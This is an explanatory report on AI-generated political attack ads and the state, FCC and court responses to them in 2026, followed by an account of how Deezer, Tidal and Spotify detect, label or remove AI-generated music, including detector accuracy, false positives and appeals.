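### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, kept a running list of political ads that AI had generated or enhanced. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 ads, with at least $80 million spent on them, by September 4. By October 11 the group had found 220 ads, with $137 million spent on them, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). Some of the additions may have been older ads that the researchers had only just identified. The list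 also includes ads that AI generated only in part, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). In Deck's post-election figures, Republican-affiliated groups account for 90% of the ads.

James Talarico, the Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was a regular target of AI-generated ads. In one, posted on YouTube with a small "AI Generated" label in the corner, a convincing AI version of him reads aloud what appear to be his own old tweets and adds approving remarks such as "so true". The campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, made an ad in which an AI Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon and declares that God was non-binary. Super PACs made others, which a Texas station could refuse. But the station would have to show the crayon ad if Paxton's campaign bought time for it and it included Paxton's own voice or picture.

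The ads varied in both content and disclosure. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. It did not disclose its use of AI, and Georgia law doesn't require it to. In Michigan, the super PAC Front Line Action disclosed its use of AI on screen and aloud in an ad that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards such as "Death to America", a much more serious insinuation than the one in the Ossoff ads. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, but some of those, like the Ossoff ads, broke no disclosure law.

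Nobody appears to have counted the AI ads that stations refused. Section 315 requires stations to keep a public file of requests for political airtime and to record whether they accepted them, but a count based on these files would miss many removals. When a station pulls an ad after a complaint, the sponsor often sends a revised version to run in the same slots, and the purchase stays on the record as accepted.

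### The FCC's 2024 disclosure proposal

On May 22, 2024, the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a plan to make broadcasters disclose AI in political ads. The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines that July to seek comment on it. The law firm Pillsbury, which has a communications practice, set out what a station would have to do:

- ask every buyer of political airtime whether the ad contained AI-generated content;
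- air a standard announcement, immediately before or during the ad, that AI had generated some or all of the information in it;
- put the same statement in its public political file.

The proposal would have covered ads from both candidates and outside groups. Stations would have had to add an AI notice even to ads they had no power to refuse, leaving the ads themselves unchanged. The duty to ask would also have prevented stations from benefiting from not knowing, as media companies can under New York's law on synthetic performers.

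Broadcasters objected on practical grounds. Pillsbury argued that a station selling a 30-second slot has no spare five seconds for an announcement and would have to take the time from a programme or another advertiser. The agency placing an ad may not know how somebody else made it. A station carrying a network programme may have no contact with the advertiser and no way to insert a notice. Pillsbury also asked what a station should do if the buyer denied using AI and a third party later said otherwise.

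A stronger objection was that the proposal's definition was too broad. It covered any use of AI, even to adjust the contrast of a picture. Rick Kaplan, the NAB's chief legal officer, argued in TV Technology's *FCC Proposed AI Rules for Broadcasters Risk “Doing More Harm Than Good”* that viewers would come to suspect every ad and find it harder to spot the misleading ones. Pillsbury expected people used to seeing notices on television to mistake unlabelled online ads for genuine ones. Both effects are plausible, and a rule limited to realistic depictions of things that never happened would have reduced the problem Kaplan described.

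Kaplan also said that deepfakes were "not prevalent on broadcast TV or radio". That was a reasonable argument in September 2024, but not two years later. Spending on AI ads in the 2024 elections came to only about $60,000, if the 2026 total was more than 3,000 times as large.

The remaining dispute was over the FCC's authority. The FCC does not regulate social media or most streaming, and Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, said the rule would worsen the imbalance between broadcasters and streaming services. Sean Cooksey, who chaired the Federal Election Commission (FEC), wrote to Rosenworcel that only the FEC could regulate disclaimers on political ads. The comment period ran into October, too late for the rule to apply to the 2024 election. Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC never adopted it. The FEC also declined to write a new rule and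 said that its existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates applied whatever technology a campaign used.

The FCC has used its existing powers against AI in politics. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged robocalls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters to save their votes for November. The FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, $2 million, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising*. The agency relied on laws against falsified caller ID, so it could penalise both the maker and the distributor without a rule about AI.

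### State laws on makers and distributors

There was no federal rule, so states wrote their own. By June 2026, more than 30 had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Most require a disclaimer. Some, including Maryland and Texas, also ban realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters. Others give people a right to sue over the use of their voice or likeness.

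Whom a law binds matters more to a station. The table sorts several state laws by whom they bind, based on Dickinson Wright's account of the laws in mid-2024, when 15 states had them, and on Broadcast Law Blog for New York.

| Whom the law binds | Example | Position of a station that carries the ad |
|---|---|---|
| The maker or sponsor | Wisconsin | Exempt, apparently even for outside groups' ads |
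| The maker or sponsor, by implication | Florida | No express exemption, but the law seems to cover only those who pay for, sponsor or approve the ad |
| The maker, and a distributor that tampers | Indiana | Liable only if it removes the required disclosure |
| Both, except for ads that stations must carry | Idaho | Exempt for candidates' ads, exposed for outside groups' ads |
| Both, with conditions | New York | Some or all exemptions apply only if it tells advertisers that AI in political ads must comply with state law |
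| Anyone who disseminates the ad | Minnesota | Could in theory be liable for an ad it is paid to run |

None of these state laws applies only to distributors. Broadcast Law Blog reports that most, but not all, of the states exempt stations when the no-censorship rule applies. A station in a state without the exemption could face a state penalty for airing an ad that federal law forbids it to refuse. It would have a strong argument that the federal rule prevails, since the Supreme Court accepted much the same argument from WDAY.

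Some states make a distributor liable only if it knew the ad was a deepfake, which again rewards stations for not asking. New York's condition is better designed because a station has to do something to earn its exemption. But posting a policy statement on a website takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to look at the ad.

Laws aimed at the makers of AI-generated ads are slow to enforce. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat running for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint over ads by the incumbent, Dan Patrick. They showed an AI version of her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's deepfake ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that the period should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called them obvious parody (Walker 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes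 are starting to draw legal threats*). *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin 2026, Associated Press) found that state laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures.

### The Montana ruling

Montana's law, passed in 2025, covers AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive voters. Campaigns may not run such ads within 60 days of an election without a prescribed disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Violations can lead to civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

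A political committee called Accountability in State Government posted flyers about state legislators' voting records. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and one showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute represents the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel. After three candidates complained, the state's commissioner of political practices, Chris Gallus, opened an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints because the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer, the Billings station KTVQ reported.

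On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that Gallus's change of mind did not end the case. She also found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Protecting elections was a compelling interest, but the law was not narrowly tailored to it. She probably found viewpoint discrimination because the law focused on injury to a candidate's reputation, and so treated criticism more harshly than praise.

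Her order is preliminary and protects only Bartel and his committee. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that it cleared the way for their planned general election advertising. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, though anyone it prosecutes will probably cite the ruling. The case was about printed flyers, but the reasoning isn't specific to print, so a television advertiser could raise the same objection.

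Other courts had reached similar conclusions. In *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes in 2025. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but held that the law was unconstitutionally vague and was not the least restrictive way to serve that interest. He had already struck down a companion law that made large online platforms remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230. In January 2026 a court rejected Hawaii's law, which punished distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate's reputation or prospects. The court objected that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while Hawaii required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A state law modelled on defamation and fraud would have a better chance in court,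 but it would add less to the defamation law that stations already worry about.

### The advertisement about Marsha Blackburn

In July 2026 a Virginia nonprofit, the American Exceptionalism Institute, began running an ad about Senator Marsha Blackburn, then the leading Republican candidate for governor of Tennessee, that parodied a drug commercial. A woman resembling Blackburn parties with pharmaceutical executives, businessmen exchange briefcases of money, and a jingle claims that they paid her to pass their bill. The ad lists the "side effects" of paying her, including more than 20,000 overdose deaths in the state, and calls her "Queen Pharma Mama".

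The jingle referred to a real bill, a 2016 law co-sponsored by Blackburn that made it harder for federal agents to stop suspicious shipments of opioids. The *Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* investigated the law, and WPLN News, a Nashville public radio station, noted that she had received $120,000 in contributions from the drug industry. However, the jingle described a purchase, and contributions are not bribes.

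Estimates of the cost vary. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* put the group's spending in the Nashville area at nearly $500,000. In a campaign-finance complaint, a Blackburn supporter estimated more than $463,000 across Nashville and other cities, according to Stockard and Friedman (2026) in *Blackburn backer seeks investigation into dark-money ads against gubernatorial candidate*. He had the complaint notarised on July 10, apparently before this ad began, so his figure may include the group's earlier ads against her.

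On July 27 Blackburn's lawyer, Brandon Smith, wrote to the group that the ad was knowingly false and made "defamatory accusations of bribery and criminal corruption". He demanded that the group take it down within 48 hours and disclose its use of AI. The next day, Blackburn's spokeswoman said that Comcast and Viamedia, which sell advertising time on cable systems, had pulled the ad. WPLN reported that two "TV stations" had pulled it, probably meaning the same two companies.

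The companies were free to refuse the ad because the buyer was not a candidate. Comcast's guidelines prohibit false claims and deceptive deepfakes, so it could have refused the ad under either rule. The reports included no explanation from either company, so the only account of the removal comes from the campaign that wanted the ad taken down.

Tennessee's new Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act requires a disclaimer when an ad uses a deepfake to show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. A violation is a class C misdemeanour, which in Tennessee normally means at most 30 days in jail and a $50 fine. On July 28 Smith wrote to District Attorney Stacey Edmonson, asking her to investigate and to obtain the production files and any AI prompts, the Nashville Scene reported. Edmonson confirmed receiving the letter but gave no details. Neither that request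 nor the campaign-finance complaint has led to a publicly reported penalty.

In its defence, the group could have argued that it was criticising a sitting senator, since the ad did not mention the governor's race and only urged viewers to call Blackburn. It might also have called the ad satire, since Axios described the image as obviously AI-generated.

The state would first have had to find someone to prosecute. Reporters could not reach the group's officers, and WPLN found that federal records listed the committee behind the ad as terminated more than a year earlier. The sponsor was hard to trace, like the dog-collar seller whom neither Amazon nor its customer could find, but Comcast and Viamedia were easy to find. If the campaign's account is right, both companies stopped running the ad within about a day of the letter, much faster than a prosecutor could have stopped it.

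### WSOC-TV's retracted decision

A 2022 dispute in North Carolina, which did not involve AI, concerned a National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) ad. It claimed that Cheri Beasley, a Democratic Senate candidate and former chief justice of the state, had voted to free a man charged with child pornography offences. She had joined a ruling that police needed a warrant to search his USB drive, which sent the case back to the lower courts. He went free two years later.

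Beasley's side asked stations to drop the ad. On June 2 a representative of WSOC-TV in Charlotte and its sister station replied that the ruling had not freed the man and that the owner, Cox Media Group, would not run an ad with "a false statement on material issue". According to CBS News' *TV station says its decision to take GOP Senate ad*, Democratic lawyers cited this reply to other stations, at least six of which took the ad down over the weekend.

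Cox then hired an outside lawyer, Kathleen Kirby of Wiley, who wrote that the message had been "prematurely sent" and contained preliminary legal advice. She told the Democratic lawyers to stop citing it. Beasley's allies pointed out that Wiley had also worked for the NRSC, and the NRSC answered that Cox's general counsel had donated to Democrats. Each side could therefore portray the decision as partisan, a risk that product advertising rarely carries.

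Kirby's letter withdrew the message, but the two Charlotte stations still ran an edited version of the NRSC's ad, while most stations in the state carried the original. As with ordinary commercials, one station's refusal did little to keep the ad from viewers elsewhere. The episode also shows how useful a station's written explanation can be to a campaign's lawyers, and why a station might prefer not to give one. Similar concerns might explain Comcast and Viamedia's silence about the Blackburn ad.

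### AI use or defamation risk

Most of the evidence suggests that stations act on defamation risk. WSOC-TV's message was about a false statement. In the Blackburn case, the letter demanded a disclosure about AI, but its most forceful passages were about bribery. In September 2026, Representative Kevin Kiley's campaign demanded that the Sacramento station KXTV remove an ad claiming that President Trump had endorsed Kiley (Keys 2026, *Kevin Kiley campaign demands TV station remove political ad*). That complaint was also about whether a claim was true.

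The lawsuits broadcasters remember are also about editing. Donald Trump sued a station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an ad that spliced his words to suggest he had called Covid-19 a hoax. The station argued that the edit had not materially changed his meaning, and the case was dismissed. Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, sued stations over an ad edited to make him seem to call all Republicans racist, when he had said it only of some elements of the party. In both cases the stations had kept running the ads after a warning. Broadcast Law Blog points out that a station pays for its defence even if it wins.

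This may change in states where a station can be liable for a missing AI disclosure, because its lawyers have a reason to ask about AI even if nobody complains. How strong that reason is depends on the exemptions, and court rulings like Montana's weaken it. Blackburn's case can't settle the question, because her lawyer raised both issues and neither cable company publicly chose between them.

Deepfake law and defamation law apply to different ads, so it matters which one stations respond to. If the Blackburn ad had used a human lookalike, the deepfake law would probably not have applied, but the accusation of bribery would have been just as risky to broadcast. If the group had added an AI disclaimer, the ad would have complied with the deepfake law, but the accusation would have remained. Conversely, the whole performance in the YouTube ad about Talarico was fake, but if the tweets were really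 his, a defamation claim could rest on little beyond the invented asides. It is also unclear what false fact the Ossoff ads asserted by showing him at a beauty salon.

Labels do not fully solve the problem either. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake. A station can consider this when deciding whether to air a super PAC's ad, but it has no such discretion over an ad like Paxton's. The only company that could lawfully have refused to depict Talarico holding a crayon was the one whose AI system generated the image.

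## Deezer and Tidal: detecting and removing AI-generated music

A streaming service may refuse any song, unlike a television station dealing with a political candidate. But tens of thousands of AI-generated tracks arrive every day, too many for a clearance department to question the people behind each one. Deezer and Tidal therefore rely on detection software, although their penalties differ. Deezer labels fully AI-generated songs and keeps them out of its recommendations. Tidal began doing much the same in the summer of 2026 and will start deleting such songs on December 9.

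### How a detector recognises AI music

Most music generators compose a song in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn that code into sound. Deezer's researchers reasoned that the decoder would be easier to recognise than the music, because a generator can imitate any genre but everything it makes passes through its decoder.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) compressed 25,000 human recordings and rebuilt each one with nine different decoders or decoder settings. Each copy had the same notes, words and file quality as the original, so software could tell them apart only by the decoder's traces. If the researchers had compared human songs with AI songs instead, the software might have learned a shortcut. With classical music on one side and rap on the other, for instance, it could have scored well just by recognising classical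 music.

A fairly simple neural network, trained on 0.8-second snippets, distinguished originals from copies with 99.8% accuracy. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that the generator MusicGen made from text prompts. These songs were new to the network, but MusicGen uses one of the decoders from the training set.

Afchar and other Deezer researchers later explained where the traces come from, according to Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. A decoder expands a small amount of data into the 44,100 values a second of a normal recording in steps, and each step leaves faint extra energy at evenly spaced frequencies. A step that multiplies a rate of *f* values a second by *k* leaves ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, spaced *f* hertz apart. For example, a step from 5,512.5 to 44,100 values a second multiplies the rate by eight, so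 it leaves five peaks, at 0, 5,512.5, 11,025, 16,537.5 and 22,050 hertz. Several steps together produce a denser pattern, which works as a fingerprint.

The pattern of peaks depends on the decoder's design. When the researchers trained the same design on different music collections, the peaks stayed in the same places. A small detector that used only these peaks was more than 99% accurate.

### Altered audio and unfamiliar generators

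Those scores are for unaltered files. Afchar and colleagues also tested their network after eight common alterations, such as can happen when someone exports a song or adds it to a video. Accuracy stayed above 96% after two alterations but fell to between 58% and 74% after five. Human recordings counted for half of the score, so a detector that labelled everything human would have scored 50%. With one combination of decoder and alteration, the network recognised fewer than 1% of the AI copies.

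The network still classified more than 99% of the human recordings correctly after every alteration. It apparently labels a recording as human unless it finds traces of a decoder it was trained to detect. When an alteration causes an error, the network usually labels an AI song as human, and human musicians are no more likely to be falsely accused than before.

The detector fails in the same way on unfamiliar generators. The researchers retrained the network on one decoder at a time and tested it on the others. It worked on different settings of the same decoder but detected almost nothing from a different family. Retraining on the new material restored the accuracy in both cases, but Afchar and colleagues were not very reassured, because "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method". They compared a detector to antivirus software, which needs constant updates.

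Commercial detectors have had similar trouble. Dugelay and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cros Vila and others in which one simple alteration changed how detectors classified a large share of AI tracks. The systems tested included one sold by Ircam Amplify, the company Tidal now reportedly uses. Ircam Amplify may have improved its product since.

Dugelay and colleagues found a partial remedy, a detector that compares the whole pattern of peaks and so can still recognise it after one common alteration has moved it. They trained the detector on 5,000 songs from version 5 of Suno and 5,000 human recordings, and it remained nearly perfect on files altered in that way. It is tiny and takes less than five minutes to train on an ordinary graphics card. It does not help much with other alterations, and it still needs examples from each generator.

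The human recordings in both studies came from the same open collection, published in 2016. That guarantees that people made them, but also means that they were made with little of the AI software musicians have adopted since. A singer who repairs a vocal with AI today may leave traces that no human recording in the tests had. Afchar and colleagues warn that a detector's score is not a "percentage of AI content", and that nobody has settled how a detector should treat a song with a human voice over synthetic drums. Two papers from the summer of 2026, *How Much AI Is in This Track?* and *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, address this problem by analysing the separate parts of a mixed recording.

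### Deezer's labels and the fraud behind the uploads

Deezer has run its detector since the beginning of 2025 and has labelled fully AI-generated songs since June of that year. It leaves them out of algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, but anyone can still search for and play them. In October 2026 it said that users would be able to hide them from search by the end of the year (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*).

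Uploads of AI-generated music to Deezer have risen quickly. In September 2025 the service received more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 28% of all deliveries (Deezer, 2025). By November the figures were 50,000 and 34%, and in April 2026 they were 75,000 and 44%. Deezer counted nearly 90,000 a day in June and announced in July that AI music had passed half of new uploads for the first time. By these figures, other deliveries also grew, from about 77,000 a day in September 2025 to about 95,000 in April. Some of those may be AI songs that the detector missed, and better detection may explain part of the rise in AI songs.

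People listen to very little AI-generated music on Deezer. When the service introduced its labels, fully AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of streams, according to Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*. The share is now 1% to 3%, but most of those plays seem to come from automated players. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of the 13.4 million AI tracks it had tagged in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate held across a 1% to 3% share, genuine listening to AI songs would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

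Many streaming services divide a fixed pool of royalties according to plays, so fake plays take money from other musicians. Suppose a service has $1 million for one month's royalties and 250 million genuine plays, so each play earns 0.4 cents. Someone who adds 2.5 million fake plays of their own tracks collects about $9,900, and every other musician's payment falls by about 1%. AI music generators supply the tracks for this fraud at almost no cost.

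Deezer excludes plays it judges fraudulent when it calculates royalties, so an AI song can still earn money from people who choose to listen to it. Deezer has a commercial interest in these figures because it has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026. But it also has records of who played what, which no outsider can see.

When Deezer mistakenly labels a song as AI-generated, it stops recommending the song, and recommendations may be the only way strangers would find an unknown singer. But the song stays up and its genuine plays still count towards royalties, so the penalty is fairly well suited to evidence that is sometimes wrong.

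### Tidal's move from labels to removal

Tidal is a smaller service owned by the payments company Block. On June 29, 2026, it stopped paying royalties on music it identified as wholly AI-generated, as Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reported. This rule was stricter than Deezer's because it cut off payment even when the listeners were real. On July 15, Tidal began labelling this music and added a setting that stops labelled songs from playing.

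Tidal's *AI Policy*, as it stood that August, said the company would act only on wholly AI-generated recordings, because of the limits of detection and "to avoid false positives". Tidal acknowledged that a 99% AI-generated song might go unlabelled. It planned to extend the rules to "substantially" AI-generated recordings once detection became more reliable.

On November 24 Tidal announced that it would instead remove wholly AI-generated recordings and reject new ones. It will act on either a label from the delivery company or its own detection. AI-assisted music can stay. The music site Bandcamp had banned AI music in January, but Tidal is the first major streaming service to do so.

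Tidal published several figures with the announcement:

| Measure | Tidal's figure |
|---|---|
| Deliveries over the previous 90 days detected as wholly AI-generated | 43% |
| Deliveries on November 6 detected as wholly AI-generated | more than 60% |
| Tracks already tagged | about 27 million, or 6.3% of the catalogue |
| Tagged tracks with no streams in the previous three months | 96% |
| Tagged tracks attributed to Suno | 94% |

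The 43% figure covers 90 days of deliveries, all made after Tidal had stopped paying for such music. Uploaders probably kept sending it because a delivery company sends a song to many services at once, so someone who hopes to earn money from Spotify has no reason to leave Tidal out. Removing the songs will keep them away from Tidal's listeners but will probably do little to discourage people from making them.

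Many headlines gave a different total. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) and *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (Bonifacic, 2026) both used 29 million. According to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026), that number comes from Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, who wrote on X that AI music would be gone by the new year and that this would mean deleting 29 million songs. The 27 million are the tracks Tidal had already tagged, while the 29 million is Andersen's estimate of how many it would eventually delete.

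Boles found no report that explained the gap, but new deliveries could account for it. Andersen also estimated that Tidal would turn away 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day. At that rate, two million more tracks would arrive in about 24 days, so a count of 27 million in mid-November would reach 29 million by December 9. Labels from delivery companies could also add songs that Tidal's detector had missed.

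The ban has little downside for Tidal. Hardly any subscriber will notice the loss of 26 million songs that nobody had played for three months, and Tidal no longer has to store and index them. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that unplayed songs can still do harm, because they turn up in searches and sometimes on the wrong artist's page. Tidal says it has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of copying artists' names. But its earlier rules already allowed this, and a human recording can carry a false name too.

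Withholding royalties had already stopped payments for these songs, so deleting them mainly tidies Tidal's catalogue. Listeners also lose about 1.1 million songs, the 4% that had been played at least once. Tidal did not say how many listeners had played them.

The new rule also discourages honest labelling. Until now, when a delivery company correctly labelled a song as fully AI-generated, its customer lost only Tidal's royalties. After December 9, Tidal will reject any song with that label, while an unlabelled song might get past the detector. Delivery companies that want to keep their access to Tidal have a reason to label carefully, but their customers, the ones who know how a song was made, have more reason to lie. Tidal will probably have to rely more on detection as a result.

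### How many human recordings a ban would remove

Tidal told TechRadar in June that it was working with an external company on detection, but would not name it. Music Business Worldwide has since identified the company as Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French research institute IRCAM. According to IRCAM, the detector analyses only the sound of a track and gives it a probability score. Ircam Amplify's chief executive, Nathalie Birocheau, has said the detector's false-positive rate is below 0.02%, or fewer than two in 10,000 human recordings.

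Suppose, for illustration, that the detector is better than that and wrongly flags one human recording in 10,000. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, the catalogue has about 429 million tracks, of which about 402 million are untagged. If we take the untagged tracks as a rough count of human recordings, Tidal would wrongly remove about 40,000 of them. At Birocheau's upper limit of 0.02%, it would wrongly remove about 80,000.

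Tidal could fairly reply that 40,000 mistakes among 27 million removals is one in 675. That is an excellent error rate for software, but it will not comfort the affected musicians, who each lose a recording entirely.

Establishing a rate this low takes a large test. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human recordings, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate under one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 human recordings with no errors, and confirming one under 0.02% takes 15,000. Afchar and colleagues had about 5,000 in their test set. Even a perfect score could not have ruled out a rate of 0.06%, which on Tidal's catalogue means some 240,000 recordings. Their network actually misjudged 0.3% of human recordings. It was an early research model and analysed only short snippets, so a commercial system that analyses a whole song should do much better.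 The test recordings would also have to resemble Tidal's catalogue, including recent music made with AI tools.

Wrong tags will probably matter most on songs that people play, and human recordings presumably find listeners more often than AI ones. If half of the 40,000 wrongly tagged recordings had been played in the previous three months, they would make up just under 2% of the 1.1 million tagged songs with any plays. Tidal could delete the 26 million unplayed tracks with little risk and check the 1.1 million more carefully, perhaps with another company's detector, before removing them.

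Checking delivery dates would take even less effort. Suno and Udio are only a few years old, so a recording that Tidal received before they existed cannot have come from either. Tidal records when each file arrived, so it does not have to trust the release date an uploader entered. The check would clear almost all of the old catalogues, leaving the risk mainly in newer releases.

If 82,500 AI tracks are 43% of daily deliveries, about 109,000 other tracks arrive each day. Wrongly blocking one in 10,000 of them would affect about 11 tracks a day, or 4,000 a year.

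### Appeals

Artists can appeal when Tidal wrongly tags a track as AI by requesting an "AI flag review" on a support form and selecting the option for wrongly tagged tracks. Listeners can use the same form to report AI songs that Tidal has missed. Boles noted that none of the press reports described an appeal process and urged Tidal to publish one before December 9, but Tidal's support page already offered it. GeekRadar confirmed that it remained after the ban was announced.

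The August version of the policy offered this appeal to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". Tidal allows AI-assisted recordings, such as a songwriter singing over an AI-generated backing track. If the detector wrongly calls such a recording wholly AI-generated, the songwriter has a good case but can't truthfully meet the condition. The policy also set no deadline for a decision and did not define what would count as proof.

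Correcting a wrong tag quickly was less important while the tag meant a badge and lost royalties, because Tidal could later remove the badge and pay what it owed. A song removed in the week of its release may lose most of the attention it would ever get, and restoring it a month later does not bring back fans who followed a dead link.

Musicians can often prove their case with separate recordings of each instrument, early drafts or a video of the session. But many will not have kept these, and a home recording made in an afternoon may leave no drafts. Afchar and colleagues pointed to students who struggled to prove their good faith after AI-text checkers wrongly accused them, partly because the checkers were closed products that nobody could examine. An artist given only a probability score has the same problem. The detectors built around known peaks are better here because a reviewer can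 see which peaks matched and whether they line up with a particular generator. Dugelay and colleagues mention this as a way to give people recourse against false positives.

The delivery company MusicHub uses detection more cautiously. It treats the probability that a song is AI-generated as a sign of risk and "not as definitive proof", and sends high-scoring releases to its staff for review before accepting or rejecting them. Artists can appeal in eligible cases. Because this happens before release, a rejected song does not have to be taken down from any service. MusicHub can have people review songs because it handles only its own customers' music. Tidal could not listen to 80,000 rejected songs a day, but its staff could review those whose artists object, and it could leave songs already on the service in place until staff decide.

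If Tidal removes a song by mistake, the musician may lose a year's work, but no subscriber will leave over one missing song among 400 million. Musicians will bear the harm from wrongful removals unless Tidal chooses to pay for reviewing them.

### Suno's share of the tagged tracks

If 94% of the tagged tracks came from Suno, then Suno generated about 25.4 million of the 27 million songs that Tidal plans to remove. That looks like a strong argument for watermarking songs when they are generated, since a watermark from Suno alone would identify most of the AI music in Tidal's catalogue.

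However, the figure covers only the songs that the detector found. Deezer says its detector covers Suno, Udio and similar tools for which it has examples, although it reports progress with unfamiliar ones. If Tidal's detector is better at finding Suno songs than other AI songs, Suno's share of the tags will be higher than its share of AI music.

Suno's share of all AI music could be well below 94% if the detector misses many songs from other generators. As a rough estimate, if the detector catches 99% of Suno songs, the 25.4 million it found imply a total of about 25.6 million. The other 1.6 million tagged songs come from all other generators. If the detector catches only one in five songs from those generators, there are about 8.1 million of them, and Suno's true share is 76%. If it catches one in 20, there are about 32 million, and Suno's share falls to 44%. Suno would still be the largest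 single source in most plausible cases.

The detector could also attribute some of the songs it catches to the wrong generator. The peaks reflect the decoder's design, so the detector might mistake songs from another company's generator for Suno's if the two decoders are very similar.

Deezer's and Tidal's detectors have both found AI in roughly half of recent deliveries, which is weak evidence that neither misses a large group of songs that the other finds. Both could be missing the same songs, though, since both companies probably trained their detectors on the most popular generators. A better test would be to have experts examine a random sample of untagged songs, or to run each detector on songs made with lesser-known and openly shared generators.

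Even with these doubts, Tidal's figures support having Suno mark its songs when it generates them. Tidal's detector evidently finds a great many Suno songs already, so the benefit would be mostly in accuracy. A mark would let Tidal confirm those removals without relying on a probability score, and examine the unmarked songs more carefully. Detection already depends on Suno, whose engineers could change the decoder at any time to get a cleaner sound. Every detector trained on the old traces would then need new examples.

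Tidal's rule treats wholly generated and AI-assisted songs differently, so a simple "made with Suno" mark would not be enough to apply it. A user can give Suno their own recording to work from, and the result would carry the same mark as a song made from one typed sentence. Suno knows which of these the user did and could record it in the mark.

Afchar and colleagues reached a similar view about where to act, although they work for a distributor. They suggested that regulating the large AI companies might be more efficient than detecting their output afterwards, and that watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated songs as human-made. They also called watermarking far from flawless. Tidal and Deezer would still need detectors and their own records of who is playing what to deal with fraudsters who remove the watermarks and with songs from openly shared models.

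## Spotify and Apple Music: labels that depend on declarations

Spotify and Apple Music, unlike Deezer and Tidal, rely mainly on uploaders to report how they made a song, although many uploaders have a financial reason to hide their use of AI.

### From the upload form to the listener

Suppose a songwriter writes the words and melody of a song, sings it herself and uses Suno to generate the instruments. She distributes it through DistroKid, whose upload form lets her add "AI credits", and she credits AI with the instruments. DistroKid asks for a credit if AI generated the vocals, instruments, lyrics, melody or arrangement, but not for pitch correction or for AI that only helped with mixing or mastering.

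DistroKid sends her answer to Spotify along with the title and the artist's name. These messages follow a standard from DDEX (Digital Data Exchange) that the music industry already used. According to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026), Spotify only had to add a new field. Spotify launched AI credits in beta on April 16, 2026, and DistroKid was the first distributor to support them.

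A listener then has to find the credit. According to Spotify's help page *AI Credits*, these credits appear only in the mobile app, among the song's other credits, and never as a label on the track or the artist's profile. Someone listening on a laptop won't see, for example, that the drums were generated with Suno.

The songwriter could also have left the field blank, because Spotify makes credits optional. Or she could have used a delivery company that doesn't offer them. A missing credit may therefore mean that she used no AI, that she preferred not to mention it, or that nobody asked her. Spotify acknowledges that a song without a credit may still involve AI.

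The artist's name is also a declaration, and some uploaders falsify it. *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (Bonk, 2026) describes scammers who collect royalties by delivering songs to the profiles of real bands. Spotify's tool for reviewing releases before they go live helps, because the real band knows which songs it recorded. Declarations about how a song was made are harder to check, because the company whose model generated the song is usually the only other party that knows.

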